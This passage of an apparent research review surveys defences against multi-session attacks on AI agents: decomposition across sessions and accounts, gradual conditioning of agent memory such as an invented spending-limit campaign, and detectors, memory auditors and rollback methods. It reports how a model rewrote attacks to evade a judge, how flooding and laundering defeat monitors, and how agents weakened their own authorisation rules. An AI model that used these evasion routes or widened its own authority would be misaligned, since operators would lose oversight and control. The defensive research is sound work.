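The inequality describes what an ideal reader could extract from the text, which may be much more than a real language model extracts. When Azarafrooz had a model reword the attack requests but keep file paths and web addresses unchanged, his readers missed many more attacks. That supports Isak and Dressman's point, although they did not test Magnet against attackers who try to disguise the agent's output.

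### How much splitting an attack helps

Isak and Dressman also measured whether spreading an attack over sessions makes it more effective. They gave nine models two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, which experts had divided into subtasks. An attack counted as a success if the combined output earned at least half the points on a checklist. They ran each combination of model, goal and mode of delivery 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

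| Mode of delivery | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All subtasks in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One subtask per turn in a single conversation | 26.0% |
| One subtask per session, each with a new agent | 37.4% |

Concessions in the history help an attacker condition an agent, but here the history seems to have helped the model, because it showed the pieces together. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the failures when each subtask had its own session. An operator who clears the conversation to remove concessions may therefore make decomposition easier.

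The rise was an average, and separate sessions gave no meaningful advantage against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. In the separate sessions, an attacking model kept talking to the agent until the subtask was finished. Isak and Dressman do not report how many messages each mode used, so extra tries may explain part of the difference.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* supports the general finding, using questions that weak models cannot answer and well-guarded models refuse. Decomposition helped attackers with these questions more than earlier methods did, and detectors that check one prompt at a time mostly missed it.

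### What CSTM-Bench found

Azarafrooz tested his buffer on his own benchmark, CSTM-Bench. It has 26 attack scenarios, one for each type of attack, and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios show ordinary work, and half are hard cases that resemble attacks. One kind of hard case is a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario in three ways, reading each session separately, then the full log of all sessions in order, and then only the contents of the buffer. Claude Opus 4.7 then rewrote the attack sessions that the single-session judge had flagged, making up to six attempts per session to get past that judge. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions, typically by presenting the work as authorised, much as the people behind GTG-1002 had done.

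| What the model read | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Before the attacks were rewritten, the single-session judge caught all of them, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. The original attacks were therefore visible within single sessions, so only the 12 attacks that the judge missed after rewriting test whether evidence from several sessions is necessary. Using the full log caught five of those 12 attacks.

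The buffer did best after rewriting and raised the fewest false alarms, but it would still be hard to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 users were attackers, then at the buffer's rates the operator would receive about 73 correct alarms and 1,060 false ones. Real traffic should contain fewer hard cases than the benchmark, which would reduce the false alarms.

With so few scenarios, the differences are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for recall after rewriting is about 54% to 86% for the buffer and 32% to 68% for the full log. Comparing them scenario by scenario is more informative. The buffer caught seven rewritten attacks that the full log missed, and the full log caught one that the buffer missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

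Azarafrooz's overall score ranks the full log above the buffer both before and after rewriting. This is because 30% of the score rewards keeping the buffer's contents stable, which makes the monitor cheaper to run. The full log has no buffer, so it gets full marks on this part by default. He treats the detection results alone as the fair comparison. He works for a security company, Intrinsec AI, and also tested a commercial method of ranking messages but leaves out its results.

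### Why reading everything did worse

The full log contains everything in the buffer, so a perfect reader would do at least as well with the log as with the buffer. Length alone does not explain the result, since the longest log filled only 14.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's context window. Azarafrooz attributes the result to dilution, meaning that the rewritten sessions looked like a long series of authorised tasks and the few remaining oddities looked like noise.

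Six rewritten attacks support this explanation. In each, the model flagged at least one session when it read that session alone, but found no attack when it read the full log. The buffer caught five of the six.

No attack scenario has more than 40 messages, so the 50-slot buffer never filled up or had to merge anything, and its size limit cannot have caused the improvement. The improvement must have come from discarding unsurprising messages, putting the most surprising ones first, or the different instructions the judging model received with the buffer. Azarafrooz says he does not know how much the instructions contributed. Giving the judging model the full log with equivalent instructions would help determine this.

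An agent in regular use would soon receive more than 50 surprising messages, and the buffer would then have to merge them. CSTM-Bench provides no evidence on how well the buffer would work after that.

### What the Magnet tests found

Isak and Dressman used 336 cases to compare Magnet with a single-session judge and what they call a compression detector. The harmless cases came from real conversations with ChatGPT and from failed attacks. All three detectors used the same language model.

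| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression detector | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

F1 combines precision and recall. Isak and Dressman do not state Magnet's precision, but its recall and F1 imply about 95%. All the figures fit a test set with 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. With that test set, Magnet would have caught 126 attacks and raised six false alarms, while the compression detector would have caught 121 and raised seven. Keeping evidence across sessions evidently helped a lot, but a difference of five attacks does little to show which kind of evidence is better.

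The compression detector is meant to represent Azarafrooz's method, but it differs from his buffer in important ways. It keeps 20 messages instead of 50 and selects those that most resemble descriptions of known attacks, whereas his buffer selects messages that depart from the agent's policy. Isak and Dressman also don't describe a step for merging similar messages.

That last difference matters for their duplication test. They copied the messages from one session of each attack many times to see whether the copies would push out the other pieces. The table shows recall on a sample of 100 attacks.

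| Copies | Compression detector | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 59% | 73% |
| 5× | 70% | 70% |
| 10× | 64% | 65% |
| 15× | 71% | 62% |
| 20× | 44% | 66% |
| 25× | 43% | 66% |

The compression detector matched Magnet at five copies and beat it by nine points at 15. It fell well behind only at 20 copies, when duplicates could fill all of its slots. Azarafrooz's buffer would probably resist this attack better, because exact copies have zero distance between them and would merge first, taking up a single slot. An attacker could still flood the buffer with many different surprising messages, which neither paper tests.

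Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 62% at 15 copies, although adding sessions can never remove a component from an inventory and so should not lower recall. The language model that marks the components must therefore have marked much the same material differently, and this variation was larger than Magnet's lead in the main test.

Adding harmless sessions left the performance of all the detectors roughly steady, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge when they report the experiment. The results therefore do not support another claim in the introduction to *Magnet*, that harmless sessions dilute the attack signal and weaken the compression detector.

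An inventory that only grows can also collect all of an attack's components from harmless work, a problem that short tests would not reveal. Suppose an attack needs three components, and each session of ordinary work has a 1% chance of producing each one. After 10 sessions, a harmless user has a 0.09% chance of having all three, but after 100 sessions the chance is 25%. An operator would need to let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for that to happen.

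### Attackers with several accounts

Magnet keeps one inventory per user, so it assumes that each attacker uses one account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that assumption. They used 91 harmful programming tasks with 365 components in total, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. One of their defences had a complete, error-free record of which component each request supplied.

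When this defence kept a separate record for each account and attackers used new accounts, every attack succeeded. A single record for all users stopped every attack, but also refused 22–25% of the harmless requests for the same components. The refusal rate is this high because stopping a task requires refusing at least one of its components. If each component gets one harmless request that the defender cannot tell from the attacker's, stopping all 91 tasks means refusing 91 of 365 harmless requests, or 25%.

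Those requests were designed to resemble attacks, so the refusal rate across all harmless traffic could be much lower. If they made up 2% of harmless traffic, refusing 22% of them would affect about 0.4% of all harmless requests. But the refusals would mostly affect people with a legitimate need for the same components, such as web developers.

A monitor can also try to link sessions without relying on accounts. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, compared sessions by the sequence of tools used and the writing style of the prompts. On a benchmark they built, a pair of sessions from the same campaign scored higher than an unrelated pair 82% of the time.

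That is well above chance but too weak to identify attackers without further evidence. A set of 1,000 sessions contains 499,500 pairs, and a campaign of ten sessions accounts for only 45 of them. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 5,000 false links and seven true ones.

### What carries over to conditioning

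The attack type in CSTM-Bench closest to conditioning is instruction-following decay, which develops gradually over 10 to 50 sessions. All three ways of reading the evidence caught it before rewriting, and none did afterwards. This is only one scenario, and results for other gradual attacks were better. After rewriting, the buffer caught eight of the 11 attack types that Azarafrooz labels "accumulate", compared with seven for the full log and six for the single-session judge.

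CSTM-Bench cannot show whether a monitor would detect that an agent had changed. A language model wrote each session without seeing the others, so no agent carried anything from one session to the next. All the tests also used Claude models for judging and rewriting, and other models might respond differently to the same rewritten text.

Magnet's tests leave out memory because memory would break the assumption that sessions are independent. Its method of combining evidence is also poorly suited to conditioning. In sessions 11 to 13, the purchasing agent's spending limit rises from £500 to £600, £720 and £864. If an expert added "raises a spending limit" to the list of components, all three sessions would get the value 1, but the inventory would still contain a single 1, however many times the limit rose. The OR ignores repetition, which protects Magnet from duplicated messages but also hides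 a campaign that works by repeating a small step.

The buffer would keep a request only if it exceeded the threshold *τ*, which acts like the allowance in a cumulative sum. If all ten requests exceeded it, a judging model that saw them together might detect the pattern. But a modest change to a spending limit may look like normal business for a purchasing agent, and then the buffer would store nothing.

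Conditioning through memory is in one respect easier to trace than decomposition, because the changes stay where the operator can inspect them. If several accounts help raise the same spending limit, they all alter the same note, and the operator can follow that note's history without knowing who owns the accounts.

In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied a similar build-up of harm in a shared product. Their attacker writes three routine-looking tickets, or work requests, for a coding agent. The agent handles each ticket in a new session, and the three changes together create a security hole in the program. The agent does not need to change, but its work persists and a reviewer can inspect all of it.

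Across 199 such sets of tickets, nine coding agents produced an exploitable program in 53–86% of cases and refused only twice. When four of the models received the whole change as one request, they produced the vulnerability in 0–20.4% of cases. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of splitting the work. Steinberg and Gal describe the single requests as ordinary technical descriptions, but they quote one refusal whose stated reason is that the request explicitly asks for a vulnerability.

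They also let the agents keep all three tickets in one conversation, to test whether lost context explained the failures. They say this closed about half of the gap between split and single requests, but their figures for individual models suggest a smaller effect. Success fell by 2.0 to 22.6 percentage points on the four models that also received single requests, or 4% to 35% of the gap. Seeing the earlier steps helped, but the agents still often failed to recognise their combined effect.

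Language-model reviewers had the same difficulty. When they read all three changes together, they approved an average of 24.8% of the exploitable programs, and 16.4% when they could also search the rest of the code. Five of the reviewers approved fewer, between 3.0% and 17.6%, when told to look for weaknesses as an attacker would. With those instructions, one small model caught 88.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes. Steinberg and Gal had selected the attacks using reviewers with ordinary instructions, so an attacker who expected the stricter review might do better.

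*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) links sessions through the files that agents save. In the attacks it studies, one malicious skill leads the agent to save harmful content, and a second leads it to use that content in a later session. Under the paper's defence, the agent sees where a file came from when it opens the file, and a separate model reviews actions before the agent takes them. Attack success fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. The tests did not include an attacker who could adapt to the defence, or many small changes to one file. Still, they show that a monitor can follow a stored item across sessions instead of building a history of each user.

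### The privacy cost

Any monitor that links sessions has to keep information about people who have done nothing wrong. The buffer keeps far fewer messages than a full log, but it stores them in the users' own words and selects them because they are unusual. If a customer tells a shop's support agent about an illness to explain a late return, the message may score as surprising because the subject is far from the agent's normal work.

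Magnet's inventory is small and need not contain any of the user's text. But it is effectively a list of suspicions about a named person, who would find it hard to challenge an entry if the operator had deleted the session it came from. The operator also has to let a language model read the agent's output from every session, regardless of what the operator keeps afterwards.

Combining records can also reveal facts that no single record contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this risk in agents' memories with 288 invented cases, in each of which an agent can infer a sensitive fact only by connecting details from several sessions. A monitor that connects sessions to find attacks could make the same kinds of inference about harmless users.

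Pooling evidence from many users adds the risk of confusing one user with another. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) found that an agent memory shared by all users retrieved someone else's login details for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Agents rarely used them in normal conditions. In a stress test that presented another person's login as the user's own, labeling the login with its owner's name in memory cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. The study did not test monitors, but a pooled buffer would need similar labels to keep one user's messages from counting against another.

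Methods that defeat attackers with several accounts tend to reduce privacy more. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks would help link an attacker's requests but would reduce privacy and access. Linking sessions by writing style, as Park and colleagues do, could also connect accounts that someone keeps separate for good reasons, such as one for work and one for questions about their health. Tracking changes to an agent's memory may need less personal information, because the operator can record what changed without keeping the user's whole history.

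### What comparison would settle the dispute

The designs differ in whether the monitor reads requests or results, and in whether it keeps selected text or a list of components. A fair test would run all four combinations on the same sessions with the same language model to show which difference matters. It should use Azarafrooz's own version of the buffer, with merging, and sessions that contain enough surprising messages to fill it.

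The test would also need many more attacks. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 72% and 75% recall, it would need roughly 3,400 attacks per detector. About 66 per detector would be enough to detect the larger gap between the buffer and the full log in CSTM-Bench. Giving every detector the same attacks would reduce both numbers.

The harmless cases should include people who ask for the same components as the attackers. Otherwise, a detector could score well by flagging everyone who wants a login page. Sun and colleagues also recommend reporting what happens when attackers open new accounts, try again after a refusal and learn from the detector's decisions. Each detector should therefore be tested against an attacker trying to evade its particular design.

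To cover conditioning, the test would need agents with working memories, attack campaigns that gradually change the notes in those memories, and users who change the same notes for legitimate reasons. A detector would succeed if it raised an alert before the altered memory led to a harmful action, at a false-positive rate the operator could accept. The test should also include a simpler detector for comparison, which ignores the conversations and compares each note with a much older version.

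## Reviewing changes to memory before they take effect

The purchasing agent's spending limit can rise only if the agent saves a new version of the note that contains it. An operator can therefore check each change to persistent state as the agent saves it, without reviewing the conversations. In the invented campaign, this check would run ten times.

### Why act at the moment of saving

A harmful edit is easiest to reverse before anything depends on it. For example, when an agent first notes that a supplier needs no approval, the operator can delete that one line. Once the agent has acted on the line and copied it into other notes, the operator has to find the copies, work out which orders were wrong and try to recover the money.

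Safeguards that act later may also have little effect. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) found this even without an attacker. One model kept an agent's memory up to date as permissions changed in an invented organisation, and a second model handled requests using only that memory. When the first model updated structured records step by step, the memory wrongly showed up to 45.4% of forbidden requests as permitted. When the memory contained such an error, the second model carried out the forbidden action in 99.0% of trials. With the memory corrected and everything else unchanged, it did so in 1 of 390 trials.

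The 99.0% figure partly reflects the test's design, which gave the second model no other source to consult. But an agent starting a new session often has no other source either. In the purchasing tests, an error in the structured memory survived the next update about 98% of the time.

### How ordinary conversation weakened an agent's rules

Xu and colleagues built the most direct test of changes to stored rules. They combined seven patterns of conversation, five kinds of office help and two languages to make 70 everyday conversations. In one pattern, the user grows impatient with requests for confirmation. They also made four injected versions of each conversation, for a total of 350 runs per model.

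Their Harm Score applies fixed rules to the lines an agent adds to its files. A rule matches when certain kinds of phrase occur together, such as "approval" and "no need". Each match has a severity of up to 3, and wording such as "from now on" raises it by one, within that maximum. The score for a file is

score = *W* × (*A* + *T* + *U*) / 3,

where *W* is the file's weight, from 1 to 3, and *A*, *T* and *U* are the highest severities found for weaker authorisation, wider tool use and unchecked autonomy. The total adds up the scores of all changed files.

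In one conversation, a user preparing for a team meeting tells the agent to do small tasks without asking. Two turns later, the user tells it to make this the default, and in turn 8 asks it to write down its defaults. The agent edits its long-term memory in that turn and in 12 later ones, adding a total of 69 lines. The memory file has a weight of 3 and the maximum severity of 3 on all three measures, so it scores 3 × (3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 9. A separate note that fewer interruptions help the team scores zero.

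The user in this conversation asked for most of what the agent saved, and there was no attacker. Xu and colleagues used a model to draft the conversations and told it that the messages could gradually reflect the intended drift. The results therefore show that agents turn such requests into lasting rules, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary users make such requests. The 50 conversations seeded from real chats scored lower, but still above zero.

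Seven doctoral students also judged 40 of the edits. The Harm Score flagged 86.7% of the edits that most of the students considered risky, but it often flagged edits they considered minor. It would probably miss the purchasing campaign, because "orders above £600 need a manager's approval" contains no phrase that weakens the rule.

### What StateGuard does

StateGuard, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, runs after each interaction. It compares the old and new versions of the agent's long-term files and sends each changed passage, with the text of the current turn, to a second language model called the auditor. The auditor classifies the edit as dangerous or not and quotes evidence from the changed lines. StateGuard restores the old text if the edit is classified as dangerous.

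The better of two sets of auditor instructions lists the three kinds of harm in the Harm Score and requires the auditor to treat an edit as dangerous unless it can confidently rule out future risk. The table gives results with these instructions for GPT-4.1 mini alone, then for a majority vote of GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Agent's model | Harm Score, no defence | Harm Score, one auditor | Harm Score, three | Harmful edits missed, one | Harmful edits missed, three | False alarms, one | False alarms, three |
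|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.42 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 8% | 5% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 7% | 4% | 59% | 59% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.42 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 7% | 5% | 48% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.35 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 8% | 4% | 58% | 61% |

A defence could bring the Harm Score to zero by reversing every edit, so the fall in the score doesn't by itself show that StateGuard can tell harmful edits from harmless ones. StateGuard reversed at least about half of the harmless edits. A filter that flags statistically unusual text wrongly flagged only 1–9% of harmless edits, but it missed at least 90% of the harmful ones, which read like normal prose.

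Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits and 50 are harmful. At the average rates for three auditors, StateGuard would catch about 48 of the 50 but also reverse about 540 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about one reversal in 12 would be correct. Auditing costs only $0.0021 per run with one auditor and $0.0036 with three, so the main drawback is the loss of useful memory.

### Why three auditors are not three independent opinions

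A majority vote should reduce errors if the auditors make them independently. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Auditors built on the same model may have learned the same blind spots, so when one is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too. If each auditor were wrong 10% of the time and they always erred together, three would also be wrong 10% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36–0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

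Using several companies' models does not remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Suppose three auditors are each wrong 10% of the time. If they share a single verdict in 39% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is wrong 5.6% of the time, twice the rate for fully independent auditors.

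StateGuard's results fit this pattern. If three auditors each missed 8% of harmful edits independently, a majority vote would miss 1.8%, but the vote actually missed 5% on Kimi K2.5. Shared errors could explain the difference, although the other two auditors might be worse than GPT-4.1 mini, the only auditor with published individual results.

Majority voting cannot fix the false alarms, even if the auditors are independent. When each auditor is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. If three independent auditors each flagged 57% of harmless edits, a majority vote would flag 60%. Better instructions or a less cautious default would help more than extra auditors.

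### Comparing with the last approved version

StateGuard compares each version of a file with the one just before it, which helps an attacker who works in small steps. If the firm lets the purchasing agent change its spending limit by up to 25% without review, a check against the previous version passes every 20% rise, and the limit reaches £3,096.

If the check uses the last version that a manager approved, it stops the campaign at the second step.

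| Session | New limit | Change from previous version | Change from approved £500 | Result against approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | £600 | 20% | 20% | Passes |
| 12 | £720 | 20% | 44% | Needs approval |

A change that passes automatically must not become the new approved version. Otherwise, £600 would become the baseline after session 11, and the rise to £720 would again count as 20%. If the manager refuses the change in session 12, the agent should return to £500, because nobody approved £600 either.

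The attacker can still raise the limit to £625 without review, and a careless manager can let it go much further. If the manager approves £720, that figure becomes the baseline, and the next request comes in session 14. Five approvals, each for a rise of 44%, would take the limit to £3,096 by session 20. It would help to show the manager the original figure as well, so that the request in session 18 would show a rise from £500 to £2,150.

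The same principle works for payments. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, sets a stricter rule that an agent's authority may narrow but never silently expand. Under this rule, the purchasing agent could lower its own limit, but even the rise to £600 would need approval.

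A baseline works best for a rule the operator already knows about and can measure. It doesn't directly show whether to accept a new note the agent creates, such as one that exempts a supplier from approval.

### Granting authority by origin

An operator can instead decide how a stored item may be used based on its source, regardless of its content. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, labels each item when the agent saves it. Items from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes may inform its answers, and items from untrusted outside sources have no authority.

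The label also has to remain when content is rewritten. If the agent summarises a supplier's web page, the summary is still untrusted, and so is the output of a trusted tool that received the page as input. An untrusted item can support an action only if the user authorises that particular action or two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail, and untrusted web pages don't count towards the two, however many make the same claim.

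Louck calls a defence *D* malleable if an attacker can raise the authority it gives an item by transforming the item, such as by summarising it, without consent from anyone trusted. In symbols, *D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*) for some item *x* and available transformation *τ*. Scores based on content are malleable because rewriting changes the content. Records of which item came from which can also fail if a summary loses the link to its source.

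He tested these defences on eight models. "Laundered" attacks hide an item's origin through a summary, a trusted tool or false corroboration.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% |
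| Authority by origin | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the labels are correct, the zeros follow from the rule, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule. Louck's formal proof also assumes correct labels. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and a further argument extends the result to longer runs. In another test, attackers who controlled two independent trusted sources succeeded 67% of the time.

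The labels must come from the channel that delivered the text. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack succeeded under every approval setting when the agent merely claimed that a user had asked for a memory change.

Authority by origin would stop the supplier's web page from exempting the supplier, but it might not stop the campaign against the spending limit. If an employee's chats lead to the ten edits, the edits originate from a user, and Louck assumes that attackers do not control the user's channel. The everyday conversations that Xu and colleagues tested would be allowed for the same reason. The operator also needs to record which users may change which rules, so that an employee cannot use a manager's authority.

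*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that checking only the origin of user messages does not detect whether they have been replayed, reordered or left out. For example, if the agent loses the message in which a manager withdrew a permission, the earlier message granting it still passes the check, and the agent may act on a permission it no longer has.

### Scoring the risk of each item

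Forcepoint proposes a risk score that considers content as well as origin. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes five signals. One is the source's reputation, and the other four add points to the score.

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording that asks for lasting effects, such as "from now on" | 30 |
| A supplier, contact or web domain new to the organisation | 30 |
| A contradiction with something already in memory | 40 |
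| A change to a sensitive subject, such as payment instructions | 20 |

The system can reject a high-scoring item, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. A higher spending limit would score 60 if the system treated it as both a contradiction and a change to payment instructions. A 20% rise would score the same as a 200% one, so raising the limit in small steps would not help an attacker, but legitimate changes to the limit would also score 60.

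Faizan offers a proof of concept without measured results, so the score's error rate is unknown. Louck's results give some reason to doubt its accuracy. He had a language model score stored items from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and tried different thresholds for blocking them. At a threshold that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded. A stricter threshold cut that to 3.7% but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. Forcepoint's score is also based on an item's source and whether the item conflicts with existing memory, so it could do better than Louck's.

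The two approaches can work together, with origin determining whether an item may support a payment and the score helping a reviewer decide which items to read first. The score should not give an untrusted item authority, because an attacker could then gain that authority by rewording the item.

### The cost in lost usefulness

Strict checks can remove valid permissions from an agent's memory. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited was a person entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests that the agent carried out also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who wasn't entitled to grant them. It also kept permissions that came from the right person but had the wrong scope or should have expired.

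A less demanding fix is to instruct the model to record only permissions from authorised approvers. This cut unauthorised purchases from 26.6% to 8.5% without reducing legitimate ones. But in cybersecurity tasks the same instruction raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the model more often failed to save legitimate changes, such as withdrawn permissions. Another fix is to rebuild the memory from the full history at intervals, which reduced unauthorised actions in all three areas with almost no loss of legitimate work. However, the model had to read up to three times as much text, and new errors could enter after each rebuild.

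To address the objection about false alarms, Xu and colleagues suggest that StateGuard hold a doubtful edit and ask the user to confirm it. The agent then loses less of its useful memory, but the user has more to read. In the conversation about the team meeting, the agent edited its long-term memory in 13 of 24 turns, so the user could have received 13 requests to confirm an edit.

### Reviewers who stop reading

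People who review many requests may become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Reviewing code also differs from reviewing a line of memory.

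Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts. Many users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined, and in 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. An "always allow" button has a similar effect, because each use permanently widens what the agent may do.

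More informative approval requests can help reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the relevant history. Adding a summary of the likely consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further and speed up decisions, though with wide uncertainty. For the purchasing agent, the request in session 12 could show that the limit has risen by 44% since a manager last approved it and that orders of up to £720 would now go through unseen, most of which would be missing from a request that only asked "Change £600 to £720?"

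One drawback of the summaries is that reviewers who saw them approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw only the log. Another is that a confidently worded but wrong summary could mislead reviewers. The baseline rule eases the problem in another way, by sending the manager a request only when the total change is large.

### True records that mislead

A note can be accurate, come from a trusted source and still lead the agent to break a rule. In one of Cerruti and colleagues' cases, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, but a later change limits the orders to lunches. The company's purchasing software then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". That entry describes what the caterer sells, but the model that maintains the memory treats it as permission to buy refreshments.

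An agent's own records can have the same effect. When Cerruti and colleagues added a log of the agent's decisions to the history, the models created 171 permissions that cited only that log, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. The log increased unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points and reduced legitimate actions by 14.3 points.

One reply is to store permissions separately from facts and let only authorised people change them. The agent could then learn from the caterer's listing what is for sale, without the listing affecting what the buyer may order. Like a cap in payment software, this does little to protect judgements such as which supplier to recommend, because accurate but one-sided notes can change the result without altering any permission. Louck's method does not prevent such bias. A reviewer who reads one new note at a time may also miss it, because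 it comes from the whole collection and from what the notes leave out.

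## Rolling back a memory that has already been altered

Checks on new entries cannot stop every harmful change, so an operator also needs a way to repair the memory afterwards. In the purchasing example, suppose a manager notices the £2,900 order from session 21 and finds that the agent's limit has reached £3,096. The operator could restore an old copy of the whole memory, delete the bad note, or trace and redo everything the agent built on that note. Each repair loses a different amount of good information, and some let the wrong limit come back.

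### Why some changes will get through

Even with three auditors, StateGuard missed 4–5% of harmful edits. If each harmful edit has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Agents without such a check do much worse. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 24 agent configurations in *MEMSECBENCH* and found that harmful content got into memory and stayed there in 84.2% of cases on average.

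Some entries also look acceptable when the agent saves them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an attacker's document describes a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the end date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account. A reviewer who read the note in May might have seen nothing wrong with it.

The usual response to a security breach does not repair the memory. Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that an operator can patch the vulnerable software, change the passwords and restart the agent, and the harmful entry will still be there. The agent then retrieves it and acts on it again.

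### Three ways to repair a memory

Restoring a snapshot requires the least knowledge of the damage. The system saves a copy of the memory at intervals, such as after every session. When someone discovers a harmful change, the operator stops the agent and replaces the current memory with a copy from before the change. The purchasing agent's copy from session 10 contains the correct £500 limit but lacks everything useful the agent learned in the next ten sessions, such as a new delivery address or a supplier's new prices.

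The operator can recover some of those notes by having the agent reprocess the later sessions, which takes extra model calls. Those sessions include the conversations that raised the limit, so the replay could repeat the attack unless the operator leaves those conversations out or locks the limit note.

The operator can remove or correct only the bad entry and keep the good notes. This works well if nothing else in the memory repeats the bad information. But suppose the agent wrote a summary of the firm's buying rules in session 15, when the limit stood at about £1,244. If the operator deletes only the limit note, the agent may find the summary in session 22 and let a £1,200 order through. It may also write a new limit note from the summary, which would restore a wrong limit without any further attack. Agents in the MemoryDojo tests made such copies too.

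Tracing tries to keep the good notes and remove the copies too. It has five steps:

1. Starting from the bad entry, the operator follows the agent's records to every item that the agent made from it, and then to every item made from those.
2. The agent stops using all of these items.
3. The operator checks whether any of them also rests on sound evidence and can stay.
4. The agent rebuilds useful items from sources that the bad entry did not affect.
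5. The agent redoes any answer or decision that relied on the bad entry.

In the purchasing case, tracing shows that the session 15 summary drew on the limit note. The operator restores the £500 limit, and the agent rewrites the summary using that figure and its other source notes. The notes on delivery addresses and prices stay as they are. The agent also reconsiders the £2,900 order and asks a manager, although this cannot recall an order the supplier has already received.

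| Repair | Limit afterwards | Good notes from sessions 11 to 20 | Summary from session 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the session 10 snapshot | £500 | Lost | Lost |
| Delete only the limit note | None, or £1,244 if the agent relies on the summary | Kept | Kept, with the wrong limit |
| Trace and rebuild | £500 | Kept | Rewritten with £500 |

The first step of tracing is harder after a conditioning campaign than after a single planted entry. The limit note went through ten harmful versions, and the agent wrote the summary from the session 15 version. If the operator marks only the latest version as bad and looks for items made from it, they will miss the summary. The operator has to trace forward from the first harmful version, from session 11.

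### How a missing link spoils a trace

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, studied what happens to derived items when someone deletes or corrects their source, or when a tool that they describe changes. They represent the memory as a graph, with an arrow from *u* to *v* if the agent used *u* to produce *v*. If *F* is the set of bad entries, the affected set is

*C*(*F*) = Reach(*F*),

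which means *F* and everything that one can get to from *F* by following arrows. Two entries on the same subject have no arrow between them unless the agent used one to write the other.

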